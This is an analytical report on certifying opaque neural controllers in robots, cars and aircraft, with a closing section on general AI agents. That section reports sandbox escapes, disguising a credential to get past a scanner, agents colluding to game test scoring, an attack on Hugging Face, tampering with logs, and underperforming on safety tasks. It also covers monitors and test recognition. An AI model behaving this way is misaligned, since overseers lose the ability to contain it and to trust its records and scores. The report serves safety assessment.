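Industry is to supply the detailed method. SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Once authorities recognise the standard, makers should be able to show compliance with the new rules by following it.

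The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. EUROCAE had listed a publication target of the end of 2025, while the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, the target had moved to December by June 2026. Until the standard is published, makers have EASA's objectives but no agreed industry method for meeting them.

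### ACAS Xu: proof in place of explanation

Researchers could prove statements about the behaviour of one small family of networks without explaining how the networks worked. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the results in tables. The tables needed a lot of memory, so Julian and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate them and reduced the storage about a thousandfold.

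*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then examined 45 such networks from an early prototype. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores the five possible advisories. It has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 parameters in total, while π0.5 has roughly 250,000 times as many.

The units are simple, which makes proof possible. Each adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For example, take a tiny network with two units:

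y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

We can prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3 by splitting the range at 1. Up to 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The two cases cover every number in the range, whereas tests could only sample it.

A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property and splits cases only when it has to. If it can rule out every case, the property holds.

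For one property, Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would output "clear of conflict" when an intruder was almost directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, with both aircraft near their top speeds. Reluplex found inputs that violated some other properties, and a few checks ran out of time.

The proof does not show that the chosen properties are sufficient for safety. In that example, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second, so the network's answer is sensible but probably too late for a turn to help. The proof also covers only one decision at a time, while avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. It also assumes that the sensor readings are correct.

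Bak and Tran (2022) checked whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They found encounters that ended in a collision even under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow the advice at once, and an intruder that flies straight. This strongly supports Ladkin's point about feedback, because networks that had passed many checks on single decisions failed as controllers.

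Verification tools have improved since 2017. Newer ones, such as α,β-CROWN, calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. They can settle most of the ACAS Xu checks in minutes or less. In 2022, an annual verification competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, although the task was only to prove that its answer stayed the same under very small changes to particular images.

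Apart from their size, learned robot controllers are hard to verify because their required behavior is hard to specify. An engineer can state an ACAS Xu property as limits on distance, angle and speed, but nobody has a formula that picks out every camera image containing a pedestrian. For a network that works from images, the usual property is that the answer does not change when each pixel of a given image changes by at most ε. Proving this can support the stability objective near the images that engineers check, but it does not cover the whole operational design domain. A robot that puts away dishes also has no equivalent of the tables that defined the right answer for ACAS Xu.

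### The US approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no comparable list of explainability objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for future work. The FAA wants to build on existing aviation safety practice, use industry standards, and introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower. It also wants people to treat AI as a tool rather than as a person who can bear responsibility.

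The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A frozen runway detector, for example, is learned AI. The EU's machinery law blurs this distinction with the term "self-evolving".

A US applicant is freer to argue that tests or proofs make an explanation unnecessary, but knows less in advance about what the FAA will accept. The delay to ARP6983 may therefore matter more in the United States than in Europe, where makers can at least prepare evidence to meet EASA's draft objectives.

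## What the regimes accept in place of interpretability, and what it proves

None of the nine regimes requires a network that a person can read. Authorities and standards bodies instead accept tests, audits, safeguards, proofs and monitoring after release. Some of this evidence strongly supports narrow claims, such as that an arm stops before it reaches a person. Most of it only weakly supports the broader claim that a controller will behave well in untested situations, which is the main argument for requiring interpretability.

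### The nine regimes compared

The third column uses the five meanings of explainability: a design account, an interpretable model, a causal account, a message to users and a record for investigators.

| Regime | Who receives the explanation | What they receive | Other evidence accepted | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Safety assessors | Design account | Data checks, tests, a separate safety function | Voluntary; TR 5469 is only guidance |
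| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | Integrators and operators | Design account of the safeguards, message | Scanners, limits on speed and force | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity in the EU |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Assessors | Design account, causal account of possible errors | Tests, data analysis, fault trees | Voluntary |
| EU type approval for driverless vehicles | Approval authority | Design account, record | Track and road tests, simulation, audits | Law |
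| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26 | Approval authority or another assessor | Design account, record | Safety case, three kinds of test, monitoring | No. 185 is not yet in force; GTR 26 needs national law |
| United States (federal) | NHTSA, after a crash or violation | Causal account, record | The maker's own certification, recalls | Answers to NHTSA are compulsory; UL 4600 is voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Deployers and authorities | Design account, message, record | Instructions, technical file, human oversight | Law, but it reaches most robots only through machinery law |
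| EU Machinery Regulation | Operators and authorities | Message with reasons, record, design account | Limits on task and movement, outside assessment | Law from 20 January 2027; some duties only for "self-evolving" machines |
| EASA's proposals (aircraft) | Engineers, authorities, investigators, crews | Design account, message, record | Learning assurance, monitors, limits on use | Not yet |

Nearly every regime requires a design account, which engineers can write from their own files. Fewer require a causal account. NHTSA asks for one when a particular decision needs explaining. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for one in advance, but a fault tree would probably be enough. The Machinery Regulation is the only regime that mentions telling operators why a robot is about to act, and EASA's objective EXP-17 comes closest to requiring that such a reason be true.

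The most detailed demands tend to be the least binding. EASA's 19 objectives are still proposals, while the EU's type-approval rules are law but largely leave the authority to decide how deep an explanation must go. NHTSA's letters are an exception, because they are specific and a company that ignores them risks a fine.

Where the stakes are highest, rule-makers mostly respond to opacity by restricting what the network may do. Under the draft third edition of IEC 61508, a maker cannot claim conformity for class III software. EASA intends to keep learned components out of its two most critical levels for now. A robot maker that follows ISO 10218 can leave the network outside the safety functions. In these cases, nobody has found evidence that can replace understanding the network.

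### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each mile, hour or trial, and the failures are independent. The chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If this chance is only 5 per cent, testers who see a clean record of length n can claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below p. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

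n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

| Claim | Running needed without a failure | Time for 100 machines that never pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US average in 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years at 25 mph |
| Less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for safety integrity level 2 | 3 million hours | 3.4 years |
| Less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a common target for airliners | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

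The first row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* examined whether developers could prove a car safe by driving it before release, and concluded that this was impossible for deaths, even if the car never caused one. The test would require 275 million miles without a death, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to compare injury rates.

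Engineers had reached the same conclusion about aircraft software long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined whether fixing bugs during testing would shorten the test. They took one program whose failure rate had fallen as its engineers removed six bugs, and extended the trend until the program would fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Reaching that rate would require removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

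Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. If someone with no prior opinion sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Much greater confidence must come from another source, such as knowledge of how the program works or how its makers developed it.

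According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at safety integrity level 4 but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. A robot arm that has packed cups in one factory for 3 million hours has passed the test only for that factory's cups, lighting and staff.

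### What Waymo's mileage shows

Some fleets have now driven far enough for these calculations to matter. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

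The distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not complete their test. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not give a death rate. The average of 1.09 deaths also covers all US vehicles and roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets in a few cities.

The evidence on injuries is strong. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, got almost the same result as Waymo's analysis of its own data. Their paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared federal reports on driverless cars with police reports on human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes overall than human drivers, according to Carrier Management (2026). The overall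 crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Any such comparison depends on how researchers count human crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. These choices could shift the result by some percentage points but would hardly explain a gap of 82 per cent.

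A harder problem is that the average driver is a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver of the UN rules, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent, or at most 53.5 per cent together. If the same shares held for Waymo's category of serious crashes, removing all of those crashes from the human total, but none of the miles, would lower Waymo's reduction from 95 to 89 per cent. So its cars probably also do better than sober, attentive drivers on this measure, though an exceptionally careful driver might do better than the cars.

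The EU's type-approval rules require that risk not increase in any relevant scenario, and crash totals are less informative about that. Through December 2025, Waymo counted 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where it would have expected 262 from human drivers. For rear-end collisions, it counted 57 against an expected 102. Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses while their injury record remained far better than that of human drivers, and none of its crash categories is specific enough to show this behavior.

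Another limit raised by analysts is that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo itself does not treat the mileage as proof that its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement in a safety case before each release, then uses the crash record to check whether its process works.

### What a software update does to the record

Strictly, a clean record is evidence only about the version of the software that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault and make a program worse, with no upper limit on how much worse. The only way they saw to regain full confidence after a repair was to run the program for a long time again.

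In older branches of engineering, designers can limit this loss by changing one part at a time. If a new brake pad passes its tests and the rest of the car is the same, most of the old evidence still applies. Retraining a network may change every weight, so engineers cannot identify a part that stayed the same. They can rerun old tests, but those tests cover only the situations somebody included.

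Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that dividing them would leave too little data for each version, and that safety researchers often group versions of a technology to measure its overall effect. Pooling is reasonable for judging what the fleet has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about a newly installed version.

How much weaker the evidence is depends on the kind of harm. Waymo's reported mileage grew by about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or roughly 4 million miles a week. That much driving would produce about 15 injury crashes a week at the human rate of 3.9 per million miles, and about three at Waymo's earlier rate of 0.71. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore show up in the crash data within a week or two. But if an update ran for a month without a death, the record would support only the claim that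 its death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 17 times the human average.

A maker can narrow the gap by releasing an update to a few vehicles first, which limits the harm but also means that evidence accumulates more slowly. With 5 per cent of the fleet on the new version, the comparison that took one week would take about 20 weeks.

### Simulation and the situations nobody listed

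Engineers can run millions of simulated encounters in a day, which seems to solve the problem of time. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) agrees that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. But it warns that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is correct and whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted.

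Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh the evidence it produces. Suppose engineers simulate 3 million right turns past a cyclist without a collision, which supports a collision rate below one in a million inside the simulator. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something important, such as water on a lens, and that the van would then hit one cyclist in 1,000. The expected collision rate on real roads is at least 0.01 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the limit supported by the simulation, and simulating another 30 million turns would not lower it.

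*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, covering details such as where to grip the object and how much force to apply, and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical test bed. Some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation were not met on the hardware.

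Counting scenarios has a similar limit, because engineers can only count those they have defined. The Good–Turing estimate, from statistics, gives a rough measure of what is missing. The share of future encounters that will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If a fleet logs 100,000 encounters at crossings, and 200 kinds of situation occur only once, about one encounter in 500 will be of a new kind. A fleet that meets 150,000 crossings a day would then face about 300 unfamiliar situations daily at first. This estimate is more useful to an authority than the number of scenarios the maker tested, although it depends on how finely engineers divide situations into kinds and does not indicate whether a new situation will be dangerous.

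### Audits of the process

An auditor can check that a company chose its data carefully, kept test data separate and investigated its errors. For how much this adds, Littlewood and Strigini gave a formula in their 1993 paper. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer has no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

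Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 11/12 that the next product meets its target, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that it falls short. The formula also relies on favourable assumptions, namely that the projects were alike and that somebody verified each success. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, nobody could have verified a success without the impossible test described above.

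The evidence had not improved much by 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proves. They argued that careful development makes a program more likely to have no faults at all. The claim in the standard is about failure rate, and careful development is not direct evidence that a program with faults will fail less than once in a million hours.

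This distinction is especially awkward for learned controllers. A reviewer might reasonably believe that a 50-line stop rule has no faults, but no one believes that of a person detector, whose specification usually allows a certain error rate. An audit of the training process then has to support a claim about that rate, which is the kind of claim audits support least well. Audits are still useful because a careless process is a good reason to distrust the product, but approval by audit alone would rest on little evidence about how the machine behaves.

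### Separate safeguards and proofs

The kitchen arm's scanner avoids most of these difficulties because engineers can read its logic and test it directly. For harms that a scanner can detect and stopping the robot can prevent, such a scanner is the best substitute for interpretability in any of the regimes.

Makers sometimes try to get the same benefit by adding a second network and multiplying the two failure rates, as in the earlier example of a camera and a radar. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can justify the assumption of independence when the claimed failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini explained that the assumption can fail even if two teams work entirely separately, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

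For example, suppose fog affects 1 per cent of encounters, each detector misses 10 per cent of people in fog, and neither misses anyone in clear air. Each detector then misses one person in 1,000 on average, and both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of encounters, or one in 10,000. Multiplying the two averages would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low, even though the detectors err independently of each other in fog.

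Littlewood and Strigini see more promise in "asymmetric" pairs, which combine a complicated system with a simple one that may be free of faults. Engineers multiply the complicated system's failure rate by the probability that the simple one has any fault. If a network misses one person in 1,000, and reviewers are 99 per cent sure that the backup's logic is perfect, the pair fails through design faults in at most one encounter in 100,000 on average. The hardware can still break, but engineers know how to estimate that risk. The calculation works only if the backup is simple enough for people to read or prove correct. A maker that relies on it therefore still needs interpretability, but only for a small part of the machine.

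Formal proof can cover every input in a stated range, as it did for the ACAS Xu networks. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini named two sources of doubt that remain. The proof may contain a mistake, which better tools can make less likely, and the description of the system and its surroundings to which it applies may be wrong. In 2011, they added that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without them, an authority cannot put a number on its confidence in a proof, even if it has good reason to consider the proof strong evidence.

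### How soon monitoring would find a problem

In-service monitoring is the only substitute that uses real conditions and the current software, but the evidence arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk. At 200 million miles a year, a fleet with the human death rate would average 2.2 deaths a year, and a fleet twice as dangerous would average 4.4. The authority could not conclude much from five deaths in one year, because a fleet with the human rate would have five or more in about 7 per cent of years. It might take several years to establish that the more dangerous fleet was worse than human drivers.

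Injuries, near misses and traffic violations give faster warnings if someone reports them. IIHS concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. Reports also need enough detail to trace an event to its cause. A count of late braking shows that a problem exists, but engineers who can't find the reason may have to retrain the network and wait to see whether the count falls.

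### The argument for requiring interpretability

All this evidence covers only situations like those in which it was collected. Suppose a van's network has learned to predict pedestrians mainly at zebra crossings, in a city where people nearly always use them. The van could complete 3 million encounters with pedestrians there without an accident, yet it might brake late every day in a city where people cross anywhere. The test record would not reveal this, but an engineer who knew that the network relied on the stripes could predict the failure without a road test.

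In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in general terms that people can predict behaviour under new conditions only by identifying the mechanisms behind it. They add that models tend to fit common conditions closely but miss rare events, which are often the most dangerous, and that explanation methods can expose subtle signs that precede these events.

Engineers can discover the problem with the stripes without looking inside the network, by removing the stripes from a simulated street and checking whether the van still brakes. Such experiments are often more convincing than a diagram of the network, but someone has to suspect the stripes first. The case for interpretability is strongest for dependencies that no one would think to test, and it rests on the hope that inspecting a network would reveal them. Researchers have only begun to show that this is possible for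 models with billions of parameters.

Interpretability would also help after an update. If engineers could identify what retraining had changed, they could keep the old evidence for everything else, as they do when they replace a brake pad. This may be its greatest practical value to a company that updates its fleet often. Engineers cannot identify those changes from mileage on earlier versions, however much they have.

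### The argument against

Opponents of an explainability requirement often point to medicine. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, and doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works. Examiners also license human drivers after a short test, although nobody can inspect how a driver's brain makes decisions.

These comparisons give only limited support for approving opaque controllers. A lithium tablet has the same composition every year, but a car's software may change every month. A short driving test is enough for a person because, in Littlewood and Strigini's terms, the examiner starts with strong and well-founded beliefs about how people behave. For example, someone who stops for an adult will almost certainly stop for a child in a costume. No one has comparable experience of how a new network will extend what it has learned. The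 medical comparison does support approving an opaque controller that has a long record with the same software in the same conditions.

A better objection is that requiring interpretability could delay systems that prevent accidents. According to Farrell and colleagues, systems built from explicit rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems usually cope better with complicated tasks. Waymo relies heavily on learned models and estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If regulators had insisted that engineers be able to read every network, those cars would probably not have been on the road. Supporters of interpretability have to show that a requirement would prevent more accidents than the delay would cause.

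The objection is weaker where a simpler design works about as well. If a scanner would be enough to decide when a factory arm should stop, using an opaque network instead adds uncertainty for little gain. A sensible rule could therefore require the maker to justify each use of an opaque model, and be strictest for functions that protect people.

### Whether explanations match behaviour

An explainability requirement is useful only if an authority can tell a true explanation from a false one. Vinuesa and colleagues support explainable AI but warn that explanations can be "illusory", and that after-the-fact justifications can create a false sense of understanding, especially when they imitate human reasoning. They want researchers to test whether an explanation is stable and whether it is faithful, meaning that it corresponds to what really influenced the output.

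Measurements on driving models support this caution. Priyadershi and colleagues examined cases in which a disturbance such as fog moved the planned path by more than a metre but left the model's text unchanged. SHAP, which ranks the features behind a prediction, listed the actual disturbance among its top five in 52.9 per cent of these cases. An investigator who relied on the list would have missed the cause nearly half the time, and in the remaining cases would have had to pick it out from four other candidates.

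The written reasoning was not a sensitive guide either. The action it named changed in 10 to 21 per cent of runs, depending on the disturbance, with motion blur the lowest and brightness the highest. Text that stays the same is not necessarily wrong, because a small disturbance may not change the right action.

Priyadershi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding of a 0.99 correlation between the consistency of the text and the safety of the path. This is hard to reconcile with how often the text stayed the same in runs where the path shifted a lot, unless the correlation is between averages, such as those for each type of disturbance. In that case, both findings could be right. A manufacturer could learn that fog is causing trouble by tracking how often the text changes across a fleet, even if an investigator could learn almost nothing about a single crash from its text.

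Wulff and Cangelosi's quick approximation matched the exact method on only one of their two robot models, so an authority that accepted it would need to check it separately for each new model, and perhaps for each retrained version.

These measurements show that a rule requiring only an explanation could make matters worse, because makers could comply with a fluent text or a colourful map, and assessors might then accept less testing. They do not show that faithful explanations are impossible. A rule that every network be interpretable would be hard to enforce at present, because there is no agreed test for whether someone has understood a network.

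A narrower requirement, that the maker state what its explanation predicts in untested situations, would be easier to check. The authority could choose some of those situations and test them. If the maker says the van responds to people and not to stripes, the van should brake just as early on a road without stripes, at night and for a person in a wheelchair. A wrong prediction would show that the explanation is false, even if the assessor could not interpret the network. Correct predictions would be better evidence than the same number of ordinary test runs, because each one could have proved the explanation wrong. They would not show how the van behaves in situations where the explanation makes no prediction.

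## What this implies for certifying general AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running a program, sending a message or moving a robot. A general agent can do many kinds of task. The same model might repair software, book freight or control several types of robot, depending on which tools its user connects.

When authorities approve a robot whose neural network nobody can interpret, they rely instead on a bounded operational domain, a simple safe state, an independent safeguard, countable exposure, tests that represent actual use, and control over updates. General agents usually have only weaker versions of these. The assumption that tests represent actual use matters most, because most of the other evidence depends on it.

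### What carries over from robots

A driverless van stays within its operational design domain partly because somebody has to drive or ship it to another city, while an agent's limits are instructions and software permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public benchmark. Its users had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A general agent therefore has a bounded domain only if the software around it enforces one, and a more persistent agent is more likely to find gaps in that software.

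A safe state is easier to provide, since a model that produces no output takes no further action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's controls from training to release. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The system works even if the researcher's program has no stop function, and output also stops if the central system fails. Good emergency stops on machines follow the same principle.

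Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deleting the old copies as it goes. If somebody stops it halfway, neither database is complete, and programs the agent started may keep running. If the agent controls robots, the safe state depends on the robot, since a drone, for example, has to land.

The scanner beside a robot arm is a good safeguard because the arm's policy cannot change how the scanner works, but an agent with access to software can sometimes change how its safeguards work. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked an action because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential and stated in its written reasoning that it did so to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.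 When engineers replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company warns that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the environment.

If the monitor is itself a trained model, its developer needs the kind of evidence that TR 5469 describes for a learned person detector. Cutting the network connection is more like installing a fence, because engineers can analyse it without understanding the agent. Physical safeguards still work too, so a general agent can control a factory arm behind an ordinary scanner, provided it cannot change the scanner's settings.

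The safeguards can also be slow. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. By comparison, the robot arm in the earlier calculation stopped in 0.55 seconds. A delay of hours is tolerable only if the harm builds up slowly.

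Exposure is hard to count because agents have no obvious equivalent of miles driven. OpenAI, for example, set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If one of them had caused serious damage, the failure rate would have been one in one if counted by task, or one in 10,000 if counted by agent run. Some harm also goes uncounted for a long time. Unlike a car crash, which is visible at once, a security hole left by a coding agent may stay hidden for a year.

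Control of updates carries over best to general AI agents. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a version from every user at once, which a carmaker often cannot do with cars it has sold. A developer loses this control when it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Customers can also change what an agent can do without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to the payroll system. A certificate based on the earlier tests would then provide little evidence about the new use.

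### Why the tests matter most

The failure-rate arithmetic in the previous section assumes that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. When this assumption fails for a robot, the cause is usually accidental, such as a test site without fog. It can also fail by design, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A general agent could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, because training rewards high scores and so can strengthen any behaviour that raises them, including behaviour the developer did not intend.

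Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous flaw that shows up in one task in 1,000. The system then completes 10,000 tests without a failure. If c is the chance that a flawed system would pass them all, her new estimate should be

0.05c / (0.95 + 0.05c)

| System | c | Estimate after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that behaves the same way in tests and in use | 0.005% | About 1 in 420,000 |
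| An agent that recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those | 37% | 1.9% |
| An agent that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them | 100% | 5% |

In the last case, a million more tests would not change the estimate. Faster computers would help only if they made the tests harder for the agent to recognise.

The best-documented case of agents responding to a test rather than to the task comes from July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how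 the scoring worked.

A score from such a test partly measures how well the agents can exploit the scoring. The runs are also not independent. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a restriction. If they are isolated, an average of about one will find it. If they can communicate, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds it, and then all 1,200 can use it. An assessor who counted these runs as 1,200 independent trials would greatly overestimate the evidence.

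The agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all on a small scale. Accident investigators depend on records that the machine has not altered. Exponent could reconstruct the Cruise collision from the car's logs, but someone investigating an agent would first have to establish which records were genuine.

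The incident shows that a test can cause dangerous behaviour, and that a good score may result from that behaviour. It does not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, or whether these agents would have behaved better or worse outside a test. The evaluation asked for attacks on software, and a research model not meant for release did much of the damage. The investigation was also limited, since METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to review the transcripts.

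OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is more direct evidence of a gap between tests and use. During limited internal use, employees saw unwanted behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed, partly because the model retained its instructions less well on long tasks, which a short test cannot reveal. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and found that better results on these led to safer behaviour in use. But the company writes that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

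Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model can score below its actual ability, a low score on a test of a dangerous skill does not show that the model lacks the skill.

### Safety cases for frontier models

AI developers have borrowed the safety case more openly than any other part of robot certification. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models and pointed to their use in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the record in such industries is an explicit part of the justification for using safety cases in AI. That record is weaker support than it seems, because it comes from machines with a defined use and a safety case is only as good as the evidence behind each claim.

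OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

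The November document divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not trust the model's training alone to prevent harm. Before internal use, engineers test the model partly by recreating past coding sessions. Employees then use it outside isolation, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so its own behaviour matters more. The most capable models also undergo outside testing before public release.

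On understanding, OpenAI asks whether people can monitor the model. A model that writes down an intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing anything. Being able to monitor a model is a much weaker requirement than interpretability, because it concerns the text the model produces and not the computation behind it. The text was useful in the credential case, where the model stated its purpose. But a monitor that reads only text can miss a problem, as the NVIDIA driving pilot showed.

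OpenAI wants other developers to adopt a similar check. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company proposes that the first shared check test how well people can monitor a model. It does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

Cotra (2026), who also worked on METR's investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing companies' safety claims puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute. They publish results on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to do well on the benchmark. An IEC 61508 assessor can check a stop function against an agreed safety integrity level, but nobody has agreed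 on how to measure an agent's tendency to evade control.

### What lawmakers ask about understanding

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers who sign it must write a framework for managing severe risks and, before release, a report that describes the model and justifies releasing it. They must also reduce the chance that a model misleads its evaluators, a problem that the rules for robots hardly address. The code requires test evidence and a description of the model's design, but not an interpretable model.

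OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer applies these duties. It covers models that fall under the AI Act or California's frontier AI law, mainly those that OpenAI has released. In some cases it also covers internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. Covering internal use matters because the July incident happened inside the company.

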